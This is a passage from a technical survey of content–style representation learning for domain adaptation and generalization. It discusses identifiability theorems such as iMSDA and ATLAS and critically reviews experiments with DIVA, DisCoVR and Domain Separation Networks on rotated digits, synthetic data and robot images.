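The labels do help. In the earlier example, the prior for the domain code was N(2, 1) for upright digits and N(−2, 1) for digits at 45°, while the prior for the residual code was N(0, 1) for both. Rotating both codes by 45° would give the residual code an average of 1.41 in one domain and −1.41 in the other. The fixed prior penalizes this by 1 per image, so the rotated model fits worse than the original.

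Requiring the codes to be independent does not help recover the split, because the rotated codes a′ and b′ are independent too. DIVA does not enforce independence anyway. If digits and angles are correlated in the training data, the class code and the domain code are also correlated.

Some mixing also remains despite the labels. Suppose the residual code holds thickness and width as two independent N(0, 1) numbers. Rotating this pair by an angle that depends on the domain code, such as 0° for upright digits and 90° for digits at 45°, again gives two independent N(0, 1) numbers for every value of the domain code. All of DIVA's priors therefore still fit, and the decoder can use the domain code to undo the rotation. But the first residual number now records thickness in one domain and width in the other. This does not affect DIVA's predictions, which do not use the residual code, but the same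 kind of mixing can also occur in a code that the label predictor uses.

### iMSDA: a generic style and a map for each domain

Theorems that do guarantee a split build on *nonlinear independent component analysis* (nonlinear ICA), the study of when independent hidden variables can be recovered from a nonlinear mixture of them. The most influential one for domain adaptation comes from Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*. Their model, iMSDA, learns from several labelled source domains and one unlabelled target domain. It assumes that images arise as follows:

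$$z_c \sim p(z_c), \qquad \tilde z_s \sim p(\tilde z_s), \qquad z_s = f_d(\tilde z_s), \qquad x = g(z_c, z_s).$$

The content $z_c$ has the same distribution in every domain. The style starts as a generic variable $\tilde z_s$, whose distribution is also the same across domains, and a domain-specific map $f_d$ turns it into the style $z_s$ that appears in the image. The map acts on each component separately and is monotonic, so it can stretch or shift a component's values but not reorder them. The label depends on $z_c$ and $\tilde z_s$.

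Suppose two hospitals measure tissue density. Let $\tilde z_s$ be the true density on a standard scale, and let the scanner's reading be 100 + 20$\tilde z_s$ at hospital A and 60 + 10$\tilde z_s$ at hospital B. A reading of 80 then means a density of −1 at A and +2 at B. A label predictor that uses the raw reading makes errors at one hospital or the other, and an invariant-feature method might drop the reading. iMSDA inverts each hospital's map from density to reading and predicts the label from the density.

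If the map is increasing, the data determine it, because it has to match percentiles. Density has the same distribution at both hospitals, so the 84th-percentile reading corresponds to a density of +1 at each. But matching percentiles is not always right. In Zhao and colleagues' example with reversed labels, it selects the encoder that mislabels every target point. It also fails for fur colour in the example where 80% of northern animals and 20% of southern ones are white. The animal of median colour is white in the north and brown in the south, and iMSDA would treat the two as equivalent.

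### The assumptions

Kong and colleagues prove that the style can be recovered component by component. Each recovered style number corresponds to one true style component, up to reordering and an invertible change of scale. The proof needs these conditions:

- Each image comes from exactly one combination of codes. The leaning 1, which fits two combinations of angle and slant, breaks this condition.
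- Every value of every hidden component can occur in every domain, with a smooth density. The rotated digits break this as well, because each domain contains a single angle.
- Within a domain, the hidden components are independent of one another. If the ten digits form ten clusters in a content code of two numbers, knowing one number usually helps to predict the other, which violates the condition.
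- The style distributions differ enough between domains, in a sense that the next example makes precise.

When the style is a single number, the last condition concerns the first and second derivatives of log p(z_s|d). For N(μ, σ²) these are −(z − μ)/σ² and −1/σ². Subtracting the pair for one domain from the pairs for two others gives two vectors, which must not be parallel at any z. For the domains N(0, 1), N(1, 1) and N(0, ½), subtracting the first pair from the other two gives (1, 0) and (−z, −1), which are never parallel. If the domains differ only in their means, every vector has a second entry of zero, so all the vectors are parallel and the condition fails however many domains there are.

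The model also assumes that each class has the same frequency in every domain, so iMSDA shares the weakness of invariant features when class frequencies change.

### The training objective

iMSDA is a VAE with an additional invertible network for each domain, which plays the role of $f_d$. The encoder computes $z_c$ and $z_s$ from the image, and the decoder redraws the image from them. The domain's network converts $z_s$ back into $\tilde z_s$, and the label predictor reads $z_c$ and $\tilde z_s$. The loss is

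$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha_1 L_{\text{ent}} + \alpha_2\Big(\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_c,\tilde z_s\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big).$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the label loss on the source images, and $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy of the predictions on the target images. Training lowers this entropy to make the predictions confident. The bracket contains the reconstruction error and a KL penalty. DIVA gives each domain its own prior, while iMSDA moves the codes of every domain to one common prior.

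iMSDA can classify an image only with the map for that image's domain, and it learns the target domain's map from unlabelled target images. It therefore cannot be applied to a domain absent from training, such as digits rotated by 75° in domain generalization.

### Counting domains

Why the number of domains matters is easiest to see in a simpler theorem by Li, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. Suppose that a true and a recovered model both fit the images of every domain. For a given image, the difference in log density between domain j and domain 0 must be the same in both models. The recovered content contributes nothing to this difference, because its distribution is the same everywhere. Differentiating with respect to a recovered content number $\hat z_k$ therefore gives

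$$\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\left[\frac{\partial \log p(z_{s,i}\mid d_j)}{\partial z_{s,i}} - \frac{\partial \log p(z_{s,i}\mid d_0)}{\partial z_{s,i}}\right]\frac{\partial z_{s,i}}{\partial \hat z_k} = 0 .$$

The unknowns are the $n_s$ derivatives on the right, where $n_s$ is the number of style components. Each domain beyond the first supplies one equation. With $n_s + 1$ sufficiently different domains, all these derivatives must be zero, so the true style depends only on the recovered domain code, not on the recovered content code.

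Kong and colleagues also want to separate the style components from one another. They differentiate twice, which doubles the unknowns and raises the requirement to 2$n_s$ + 1 domains. The unlabelled target counts towards this total because the argument does not use class labels. A benchmark with four domains, such as PACS, therefore supports only one style component, as two would require five domains.

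| Experiment | Numbers in the domain code | Domains needed to recover each component | Domains needed to recover the style as a block | Domains used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iMSDA on PACS and on Office-Home | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| DIVA on rotated digits | 64 | 129 | 65 | 5 |

Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Kong and colleagues also tried style codes of two and eight numbers on PACS, both above the limit of one. The row for DIVA is only indicative, because its model differs from iMSDA's. A large code may also have few changing components, because the KL penalty can leave most of its numbers unused, and the rotation angle itself is a single number. But both theorems assume that the model's domain code has the right size. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) studies the case where that size is unknown.

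The counts are sufficient conditions, so a model that exceeds them has lost its guarantee and may still find a good split.

Li and colleagues also use class labels to get more distributions from the same number of domains. They divide the hidden variables into four groups, according to whether the domain, the label, both or neither affects them, and count each combination of domain and class separately. Four domains and the seven classes of PACS give 28 combinations, enough for 27 hidden variables that the domain or the label affects. But variables that depend on the domain alone have only four different distributions however many classes there are, so the theorem's conditions allow at most three of them. The target domain also has no true labels, so the model has to estimate them.

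### The gap in the guarantee for content

Kong and colleagues claim to recover the content only as a block, meaning that the recovered content code is an invertible function of the true content, with no style mixed in. The equations above do not establish this, because they show only that the true style depends on nothing but the recovered domain code. The recovered content could still depend on the true style.

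To close the gap, Kong and colleagues add a condition that they call *domain variability*. If a set of code values has positive probability in every domain and cannot be described by restricting the content alone, its probability must differ between at least two domains. They think a set that violates this condition is very unlikely to exist when there are many sufficiently different domains.

But such a set always exists. One example is the set of cases in which the first content number is above its median exactly when the first style number is positive. This set has probability ½ in every domain, because the content number is above its median half of the time, whatever the style and the domain. No model that satisfies the other assumptions can therefore satisfy domain variability, so the theorem about content, as stated, applies to no model. Li and colleagues reuse the condition for their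 fourth group of variables, and *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) assumes a similar one.

A recovered content code can have the same distribution in every domain and still lead to wrong predictions in the target. Suppose the content is two independent N(0, 1) numbers and the label is 1 when the first is positive. The style is a single number with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 in each domain, and its mean is between −2 and 0 in the source domains and 2 in the target. Suppose also that the recovered code equals the true content when the style is below 0.5 and the true content rotated by 180° when the style is above 1.5, with the angle changing smoothly in between. The code is still two independent N(0, 1) numbers in every domain, and a decoder that undoes the rotation lets the model fit all the images perfectly. A label predictor trained on this code in the source domains makes almost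 no errors there and is wrong on almost every target image.

No separation loss can detect this mixing, because the content code has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of the domain code. The entropy loss does not help either, since the wrong predictions can be confident. In practice a network may well avoid the rotation because a decoder that has to undo it is harder to learn, but this depends on the network and its training, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

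### Matched pairs

Pairs of images with the same content but different styles would rule out the rotation. The code above gives the same content opposite values in a source style and in the target style, so a loss that requires the two values to match would penalize it.

Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, prove recovery from such pairs without a decoder. Their model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting the representation of one observation from that of a related one and never redraws the input. They assume that all hidden variables together follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every coordinate, and that the next state is a weakened copy of the current one plus normal noise:

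$$z^{(2)} = \rho z^{(1)} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\epsilon, \qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

An earlier result for this setting shows that the best predictor recovers the whole hidden state up to an orthogonal matrix Q. The nonlinear mixing is then gone, but Q can still mix content and style. Writing $A_{12}$ for the part of Q that carries style into the recovered content code, the content codes of a matched pair differ by

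$$\hat z_c^{(1)} - \hat z_c^{(2)} = A_{12}\,\big(z_s^{(1)} - z_s^{(2)}\big).$$

If the codes agree in every pair, and the pairs together vary the style in every direction, $A_{12}$ must be zero. Because Q is orthogonal, the part that carries content into the style code is then zero too. Different pairs can vary different aspects of the style, so one set can change the camera angle and another the lighting. But if angle and lighting always change in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two never changes, and the model cannot distinguish it from content.

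Hua and colleagues also bound the size of $A_{12}$ when the codes agree only approximately. If the average squared disagreement is at most ε, and the average squared style change is at least μ in every direction, the size of $A_{12}$ is at most √(ε/μ). With ε = 0.01 and μ = 1, the bound is 0.1. With μ = 0.01, the bound is 1, which doesn't restrict a content code of one number because no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1.

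The pairs are hard to obtain. The rotated digits have them because each domain contains the same 1,000 images at a different angle, although DIVA does not use the matching. Two hospitals, however, rarely scan the same patient. The assumption of a normal distribution that stays the same over time is also strong, and Hua and colleagues assume that the sizes of the content and style codes are known.

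### The linear case

In a linear model, much weaker conditions suffice. Gu, Liao and Cai (2026), in *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS*, study

$$x = B\,z_c + A_d\,z_s + \text{noise},$$

where the matrix B, which turns the shared factors into measurements, is the same in every domain and $A_d$ is specific to each. One motivation is hospital records, in which different sites encode the same clinical state in different ways. The distributions of both groups of factors may change freely between domains.

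With three measurements, one shared factor and one domain-specific factor, the signal in each domain lies in the plane spanned by the shared and the domain-specific direction. Two different planes intersect in a line, which is the shared direction B. Two domains are therefore enough here, and in general the number of domains needed does not have to grow with the number of factors. The essential condition is that no other direction is common to all domains. If the two planes coincide, the domain-specific factor looks shared.

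Finding B does not yet separate the factors, because for any number c

$$B z_c + A_d z_s = B\,(z_c - c\,z_s) + (A_d + c\,B)\,z_s .$$

The model on the right mixes style into the shared factor. Gu and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the shared and domain-specific factors are uncorrelated. If both have variance 1 and c = 0.5, the mixed factor has a covariance of −0.5 with the style, which violates the assumption. In the nonlinear example, the rotated content code was fully independent of the style, so even assuming full independence would not exclude it.

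The domain-specific factors are also identified only up to an invertible transformation that can differ between domains, so a predictor that uses them in one domain cannot be applied in another. ATLAS, the estimation method, uses *auxiliary labels* to align them across domains. These labels are noisy stand-ins for the outcome that are available in more domains than the outcome itself. For a new domain without auxiliary labels, Gu and colleagues prove that predicting from the shared factors alone is the unique choice that minimises the worst-case error. In their setting, these results support using only the shared code for domain generalization, and adding to it when some information about the target is available.

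### When the content itself changes

The frequency of fur colour differs between regions, so fur colour fits neither iMSDA nor any model with a fixed distribution of content. The model of Liu and colleagues allows this distribution to change. In their model, all other variables derive from two independent noise variables, $n_c$ and $n_s$. The content depends on $n_c$, the style on the content and $n_s$, and the label on the content alone.

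They show first that the data cannot determine this whole model. Suppose that in one version

$$z_c = n_c, \qquad z_s = z_c + n_s, \qquad x = f(z_c, z_s),$$

and that in another

$$z_c = n_c, \qquad z_s = n_s, \qquad x = f(z_c,\; z_c + z_s).$$

With $n_c = 1$ and $n_s = 2$, both versions produce the image $f(1, 3)$, and they agree for all other values too. We therefore cannot determine from any amount of data whether content influences style, as it does in the first version but not in the second. The content is the same in both versions and the label depends only on the content, so we can predict the label without knowing which version is true.

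Liu and colleagues recover the content by using the domain label and then the class label. First, nonlinear ICA uses the changes between domains to recover all the noise variables, up to reordering and rescaling. Because the order is unknown, they then use the class labels from the source domains to identify which variables belong to the content. This works because only the content noise influences the class label. The unknown scale does not matter, because the label predictor can adapt to it.

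The labels safely identify the content only within a single domain. If a disease is more common at a hospital with brighter scans, brightness predicts the disease in the pooled data even though it doesn't affect the disease. Liu and colleagues add a term to their training objective for the information that the recovered content noise carries about the label, and they compute it on the pooled source domains. A perfectly fitted model would gain nothing by adding brightness to the true content, but an imperfect one might.

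The number of domains is again a limit. All the noise variables change here, so the usual requirement of 2n + 1 domains applies to their total number n, and even one content and one style variable need five domains. The synthetic test by Liu and colleagues has one variable of each kind and five domains, and their model recovered the content noise with a correlation of 0.96. PACS has only four domains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real applications may have too few and try to compensate with a stronger penalty on dependence between the codes, but the rotation argument shows that independence alone cannot make up for missing domains.

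Gao, Bondell and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generalization via content factors isolation*, separate the factors differently. In their two-level model, the distribution of content depends only on the class, while the distribution of style also depends on the domain. Content and style can depend on each other. They derive conditions for recovering the content as a block and the style component by component, and their VAE predicts from the content alone.

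The two models classify the same feature differently. In the fur example, 97% of Arctic foxes are white in the north and 69% in the south. Fur colour is therefore style for Gao and colleagues, and their predictor discards it. For Liu and colleagues it is content, because a white animal has the same probability of being an Arctic fox in both regions. A recovery theorem guarantees that a model finds the content its assumptions define, which may not be the best basis for prediction. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the hidden variables more finely, into causes of the label, effects of the label and other causes of those effects, so that a model can handle different types of shift.

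### From a perfect fit to a trained network

The theorems for iMSDA and related methods assume that the model matches the distribution of images in every domain exactly. In practice, a network is fitted only approximately, on finite data, and the theorems' conditions give little indication of how much of the split can still be recovered.

Kong and colleagues tested this with synthetic data that followed their model, with two content and two style numbers. Five domains should be enough to recover the two style components. They scored recovery from 0 to 1, by correlation for the style and by explained variance for the content:

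| Domains | Style | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The scores rise gradually and do not jump at five domains. They vary between the three runs for each setting, and the style score at five domains has a standard deviation of 0.15. The content scores show that training avoids the worst mixing in a small problem, although the theorem does not rule it out.

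A condition can also hold but be useless in practice. If N(0, 0.99) replaces N(0, ½) in the earlier example with three domains, the vectors are still not parallel, so the theorem applies, but it now relies on a 1% difference between two variances. Even if a researcher could observe the style directly, they would need about 40,000 images per domain to reduce the standard error of that difference to the size of the difference itself.

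The training objective may not favour an exact fit either. On PACS, iMSDA weights the reconstruction and KL terms, which are meant to match the distribution of images, at 0.00005 relative to the label loss. The ELBO is also only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so the model that maximises it can differ from the one that fits best.

Different random starts can lead to different splits, and the results of Locatello and colleagues suggest that a researcher without the true factors cannot tell which run succeeded. Labels from the source domains help but may not be enough, since source accuracy is perfect in the example with the 180° rotation. Locatello and colleagues also found that stronger penalties made the codes sampled from the encoders' output distributions less correlated but, for most methods, made the means of those distributions more correlated. Classifiers usually take the means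 as input, as DIVA's does, so a penalty on sampled codes may not separate the values they receive.

For the linear model, Gu and colleagues bound the error for a finite sample. An error in the estimated matrices affects the recovered factors only through its square, so an error of 0.1 contributes on the order of 0.01. They offer these bounds as a benchmark for future work on nonlinear models.

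## Controlled experiments: known factors and removed losses

Researchers can check a learned split between domain-invariant and domain-specific factors against the truth when they build the data themselves, for example by rotating digits by set angles. They can't do this with hospital scans, because the true factors are unknown. They can still run an ablation, in which they remove one loss from a system, retrain it and compare the accuracy. This measures how much the loss contributes to that system's accuracy, but not whether the codes match the true factors.

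A model can recover the factors of its training domains and still fail in a new one. Testing for this requires images from a domain absent from training, which several of these experiments lack. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) ran the largest of these experiments, on images of a robot, in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. Two of their five tests used images from a new domain.

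| Experiment | True factors known? | Test domain absent from training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DIVA on rotated digits | Yes | Yes |
| DisCoVR on three synthetic data sets | Yes | No |
| VAEs on robot images | Yes | In two of five tests |
| Ablation of Domain Separation Networks | No | No, training includes unlabelled target images |
| Ablation of VDN on PACS | No | Yes |

### Rotated digits

In *DIVA*, Ilse and colleagues took 100 images of each handwritten digit from MNIST and made copies of all 1,000 rotated by 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75°. With the upright originals, this gives six domains. They trained on five domains and tested on the sixth, leaving out each angle in turn, and repeated every run ten times. The table gives the accuracy of DIVA, DANN and, as an ablation, a VAE with a single code.

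| Angle left out | DANN | VAE with one code | DIVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 86.7% | 88.4% | 93.5% |
| 15° | 98.0% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| 30° | 97.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| 45° | 97.4% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| 60° | 96.9% | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| 75° | 89.1% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| Average | 94.3% | 93.9% | 97.2% |

DIVA was the most accurate at every angle. Three other methods averaged between 95.2% and 95.8%. The standard error of DIVA's average is 1.3 points, which is large compared with its lead over them because it reflects the differences between angles. For any single angle, the standard error over the ten runs is at most 0.4 points.

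About 60% of DIVA's gain over DANN comes from 0° and 75°, the two ends of the range. When the missing angle lies between two training angles, all three methods exceed 96%, partly because every domain contains the same 1,000 handwritten digits. If 30° is missing, for example, the network has already trained on each test digit at 15° and 45°, so the experiment tests a new angle but no new handwriting. Ilse and colleagues point out that researchers on domain generalization do not distinguish interpolation from extrapolation, and that interpolation seemed easier in all their own experiments.

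In a second experiment, Ilse and colleagues tested DIVA at 75°. It reached 93.0% accuracy when trained on the other five angles. Accuracy fell to 73.8% when they also withheld the 60° images, which left 45° as the nearest training angle. When they withheld the 30° images instead, accuracy was 93.1%. Both reduced training sets had four angles and 4,000 images, so the 19-point loss comes from the distance to the nearest training angle and not from the smaller training set.

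The high averages are therefore limited evidence of invariance. If the class code contained no information about rotation at any angle, it would not matter much which training angle was missing. DIVA's class code seems to be invariant to rotation only near the training angles.

Adding the 60° images back without class labels raised accuracy from 73.8% to 80.6%, recovering about a third of the lost accuracy. DIVA can therefore learn something from a domain with no labels, but the labels on the 60° digits improved accuracy more than the images did. Ilse and colleagues also added unlabelled images from the five training angles, up to nine times as many as the labelled ones, but average accuracy rose by no more than 0.3 points.

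Two gaps in the design affect the comparison with other methods. First, Ilse and colleagues chose DIVA's loss weights and code sizes by training on 0° to 45° and testing on labelled images at 60°. Such labels would not be available for a truly unseen domain. Second, they report no results for plain training on the rotated digits, so it is unclear from these results whether DIVA or DANN improves on it.

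### What the digit codes contain

Ilse and colleagues trained a small DIVA in which each code has only two numbers, then plotted the codes. The domain codes formed five clusters, one per angle, and the class codes formed ten, one per digit. The residual code varied with stroke thickness and digit width. They concluded that the domain code contains only information about the domain, and the class code only information about the class.

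The plots support a weaker conclusion. Information about the angle also appeared in the residual code, although this does not harm a predictor that reads only the class code. The class code showed no visible clusters by angle, but a classifier can often detect information without them. The accuracies in the table also come from a larger model than the plotted one, with 64 numbers in each code and therefore far more room for leakage.

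They also drew a new value for one of an image's codes at a time and kept the others. A new class code changed the digit but preserved its angle and stroke thickness, and a new domain code changed only the angle, so the decoder uses the codes as intended. They trained with a KL weight β of 10 for this test and 1 for the accuracy results. A higher weight more strongly penalizes storing the same information twice.

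### One code against three

The VAE with one code has a fixed N(0, 1) prior and two classifiers that predict the digit and the angle from that code. It averaged 93.9% accuracy, against 97.2% for DIVA, and the gap was widest at 75°, at 9 points. Ilse and colleagues take this as clear evidence for partitioning the code.

But the single-code VAE is an unusual baseline for a study of new domains, because its training objective rewards storing the angle in the same code that predicts the digit. DIVA has separate codes and priors that depend on the labels, and it doesn't train the class code to predict the angle. The last difference might explain the whole gap. A better test of the domain code would remove it and leave the rest of DIVA in place, but *DIVA* reports no results for such a model.

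More surprisingly, the average accuracies of DANN and the single-code VAE differ by only 0.4 points, even though DANN trains its representation not to encode the angle and the VAE trains its code to encode it. From 15° to 60° they are never more than a point apart. So whether the code contains the angle hardly affects accuracy between training angles. It may matter at 75°, where DANN leads by 5 points, but at 0° the VAE leads by almost 2.

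### A model with a known answer

For rotated digits, we know the true angle but not the exact distribution that an ideal encoder would output. Slavutsky and colleagues built a test for DisCoVR in which that distribution is known. Two hidden numbers, z and w, each follow N(0, 1), and the observation is their sum, x = z + w. The domain label d is 1 if w is positive and 0 otherwise. Given x alone, the exact distribution of z is N(x/2, ½). Given x and d, the distribution of w is N(x/2, ½) cut off at zero.

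Seven models were trained ten times each, and the KL divergence from each encoder's output to the exact distribution was measured. For the shared code z, DisCoVR's divergence was 0.17, compared with 1.77 for the next best model and 3.21 for DIVA. All seven fit x about equally well, with negative log-likelihoods between 1.77 and 1.81, so fit to the data gave little indication of which model had recovered z.

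DisCoVR also has the lowest divergence for the domain code, at 10.1 against 12.9 for DIVA, but these results are weaker than they look. The exact distribution gives no probability to values of w on the wrong side of zero, while a normal distribution gives some probability to every value. The true divergence is therefore infinite for any encoder that outputs a normal distribution, including DisCoVR's, and the finite figures depend on how the calculation handled that region.

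The information that w carries about d is more telling, because d is the sign of w and a correct domain code therefore determines it completely. Slavutsky and colleagues estimate this information at 0.643 nats for the exact distribution. Their estimates are 0.151 for DisCoVR's domain code, 0.091 for DIVA's, and 0.620 for that of the Conditional Subspace VAE of Klys and colleagues. So DisCoVR recovered the shared factor well but missed most of the domain factor.

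The prior explains this. The Conditional Subspace VAE uses a fixed prior that keeps the two domains fully apart, while DisCoVR centres its priors on the average shared codes, which nearly coincide. When Slavutsky and colleagues gave DisCoVR the fixed prior, its estimate rose to 0.643 as well.

The same test also shows that zero leakage can be the wrong target. In the domain where w is positive, w averages 0.80, so x averages 0.80 too. The best inference from x alone attributes half of that to z, so the inferred z averages 0.40 in this domain and −0.40 in the other, even though the true z is independent of the domain. Because x does not fully determine which part came from z, an encoder that outputs exactly the right distribution of z given x still leaks domain information.

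A separation loss that removes all information about d pushes the encoder away from this answer. For example, the shared code in a hierarchical version of the Conditional Subspace VAE had an estimated leakage of 0.000, compared with 0.058 for the exact distribution, and a divergence of 3.99.

### Low leakage with the wrong content

The Swiss roll is a flat strip rolled into a spiral in three dimensions. Slavutsky and colleagues sampled 20,000 points from one, cut it in half across its width, and treated each half as a domain. They then flipped 30% of the domain labels at random. A good model should put the spiral, which both halves share, in z, and the position along the roll's axis in w. Because of the flipped labels, even a perfect classifier can predict the domain label d with only 70% accuracy.

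| Model | Information shared by z and w | Distance from the best possible accuracy, in points | Information about d in w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional Subspace VAE | 0.031 | 18.0 | 0.429 |
| Its hierarchical version | 0.002 | 30.0 | 0.641 |
| DIVA | 0.336 | 1.9 | 0.036 |
| DisCoVR | 0.005 | 1.1 | 0.049 |
| True factors | 0.000 | 0 | 0.055 |

The hierarchical model has less leakage between the codes than any other model, including DisCoVR. But its accuracy at predicting d is 30 points from the ideal 70%. That accuracy must be 100%, because its domain code contains almost all the information a two-valued label can have (0.693 nats). The model can reach 100% because its domain encoder receives d as an input and copies it into w, including the 30% of labels that are wrong. The code then records the label instead of the position along the roll. Separation scores cannot detect this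 failure, since a copied label is independent of the spiral.

The separated prior gave the right answer on the previous test because d was a function of w in that data. Here the same prior forces the model to treat random errors in the labels as structure. Which model looks best depends largely on whether its prior fits the data, and a researcher working with hospital scans would not know which case applied.

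The information figures are also rough. The true factors share exactly 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 with the flipped labels, where 0.611 is the entropy of a 30% error rate. The table's estimate, from a nearest-neighbour method, is 0.055, and a second estimate, from a trained neural network, is 0.024. For the information shared by DIVA's two codes, the two methods give 2.63 and 0.34. Slavutsky and colleagues report that both methods rank the models similarly, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers.

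DIVA's high leakage may be partly due to its loss weights. Slavutsky and colleagues gave its domain classifier a weight of 1 and its reconstruction a weight of 20, whereas Ilse and colleagues used 2000 and 1 on the digits. Even given the difference in input size (784 pixels for a digit image, three coordinates for a point on the roll), the training loss here did much less to push domain information into DIVA's domain code.

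An ablation of DisCoVR on the same data shows how sensitive its own split is. The adversarial classifier's weight is the only thing that changes:

| Weight of the adversarial classifier | Information about d in z | Information about d in w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.050 |

Without the adversarial term, the shared code holds all the domain information and the domain code holds none. Weights of 2 and 4 change almost nothing, but between 4 and 6 the information moves to the domain code. The term is therefore necessary in this system, but a researcher who tried only small weights would conclude that it has no effect. On real data, the researcher would also have no known true value for checking whether the weight was high enough.

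### Coloured digits with wrong domain labels

For their third test, Slavutsky and colleagues made two copies of 60,000 digit images, removed the red channel from one copy and the green channel from the other, and left the shape in the blue channel. The missing colour defines the domain. Unlike in the earlier Colored MNIST test, colour is unrelated to the digit's class. If z contains only the shape, an image decoded from z alone should show the digit in the average of the two colours. They scored each model by the root-mean-square distance between its decoded images and that average image, and again flipped some of the domain labels.

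With correct labels, DisCoVR's error was 0.064 and DIVA's was 0.065, and the Conditional Subspace VAE without its adversarial term matched DisCoVR. Differences appeared only with wrong labels. With 10% of labels flipped, DisCoVR's error was 0.073 and DIVA's was 0.115. With 40% flipped, the errors were 0.087 and 0.113. The next-best model after DisCoVR at 40%, another VAE with label-dependent priors, had an error of 0.092, and the gap between the two was about the size of that model's variation between runs.

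So DisCoVR's advantage on this test is robustness to wrong domain labels. That is useful for labels such as "treated" and "untreated", which may not describe every cell in a sample, but less useful for scanner labels, because a hospital usually knows which scanner produced an image. The score also favours DisCoVR because it trains a separate decoder to do what the score measures.

Adding the adversarial term to the Conditional Subspace VAE raised its error from 0.142 to 0.181 when 30% of the labels were wrong, and also raised it at 20% and 40%. This result is evidence against separation losses in general. A loss that removes information about d from z can do harm when d is unreliable.

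All three of DisCoVR's synthetic tests include every domain in training. Their scores measure how well the codes match known factors, and none involves predicting a class. Testing whether a better match leads to fewer errors in a new domain would require an experiment that measures both.

### Does a cleaner split predict better transfer?

Dittadi and colleagues rendered one million images of a robot finger next to a coloured cube. Seven known factors determine each image: the angles of three joints, the cube's position in two directions, its rotation and its colour. They also took 1,809 photographs of the real robot and recorded the same factors for each.

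Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 VAEs on images with eight of the twelve cube colours. Half trained without any supervision, and the other half trained on pairs of images that differ in exactly one factor, with no label identifying that factor. The VAEs also varied in the weight β, the size of the code and whether noise was added to the input images. For each VAE, they measured *disentanglement*, which is high when each number in the code depends on a single factor. This is a stricter requirement than a split into a shared and a domain part.

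Only the models trained on pairs reached high disentanglement, and 29% of those scored above 0.99 out of 1. This agrees with the argument that unlabelled images cannot determine a split and with the theorems in which matched pairs can do so.

To measure transfer, each encoder was frozen and small predictors were trained to estimate the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from its codes. The predictors were trained on images with some cube colours and tested on images with others, so cube colour serves as the domain.

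In three of the tests, the encoder had trained on all the colours involved, and only the predictor faced new ones. In the hardest of these, the predictor trained only on red cubes and was tested on seven other colours. Here, models with higher disentanglement transferred better. To see why they might, suppose an entangled code has one number equal to position plus colour, where red counts as 0 and blue as 0.5. On red cubes this number equals the position, so a predictor can rely on it, but on a blue cube the predicted position is wrong by 0.5. In a disentangled code, the number for position does not change with colour.

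The link was strong for boosted decision trees and mild for neural networks, which mainly benefited when disentanglement was very high. Trees split on one number at a time, so a code with one factor per number suits them. A neural network, such as the label predictor in each model discussed so far, can combine numbers and undo some of the mixing itself.

In the other two tests, the inputs were also new to the encoder, showing either the four colours left out of its training or the real robot in photographs. The link between disentanglement and transfer was weak for the new colours and minor at best for the photographs. Adding noise to the input images during the VAE's training helped much more, although it made no difference when the encoder had already trained on the test colours. With noise, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of the cube's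 range in each direction.

Dittadi (2022) argues in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* that researchers often overlook this distinction. An encoder is a deep network, so its code for an unfamiliar image may not describe that image faithfully, even if it separates the factors well in familiar ones.

This distinction closely matches the one between domain adaptation, where the encoder has trained on target images, and domain generalization, where it has not. The robot results therefore suggest that a clean split should help more in adaptation than in generalization. They also fit DIVA's results at 75°, where performance dropped after the 60° images were withheld, even though the clusters on the training angles were clean.

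The evidence is correlational, however. Among the models trained on pairs, those with higher disentanglement also had a higher ELBO and better reconstructions, so it is hard to say how much of their better transfer was due to disentanglement and how much to capturing the images better. Dittadi and colleagues see a practical advantage in this correlation, because a researcher can use the ELBO, which requires no labels for the factors, to pick a model that is likely to transfer.

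### Removing losses from Domain Separation Networks

Ablations of complete systems come closer to isolating the effect of a separation loss. Bousmalis and colleagues tested their separation loss on four pairs of domains. The table shows target-domain accuracy, with DANN alone for comparison.

| Version | Handwritten digits to digits on photographs | Drawn digits to house numbers | House numbers to handwritten digits | Drawn to photographed traffic signs |
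| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DANN alone | 77.4% | 90.3% | 70.7% | 92.9% |
| All four losses | 83.23% | 91.22% | 82.78% | 93.01% |
| Without the difference loss | 80.26% | 89.21% | 80.54% | 91.89% |
| With ordinary squared error | 80.42% | 88.98% | 79.45% | 92.11% |

Removing the difference loss, which penalizes overlap between the shared and private codes, lowered accuracy in all four domain pairs, by 1.1 to 3.0 points. The loss therefore probably helps this system, although the table doesn't include the spread between runs. Bousmalis and colleagues removed the loss by setting its weight to zero in their best model, which they had tuned on labelled target images with all the losses present. A model tuned without the difference loss might have lost less accuracy.

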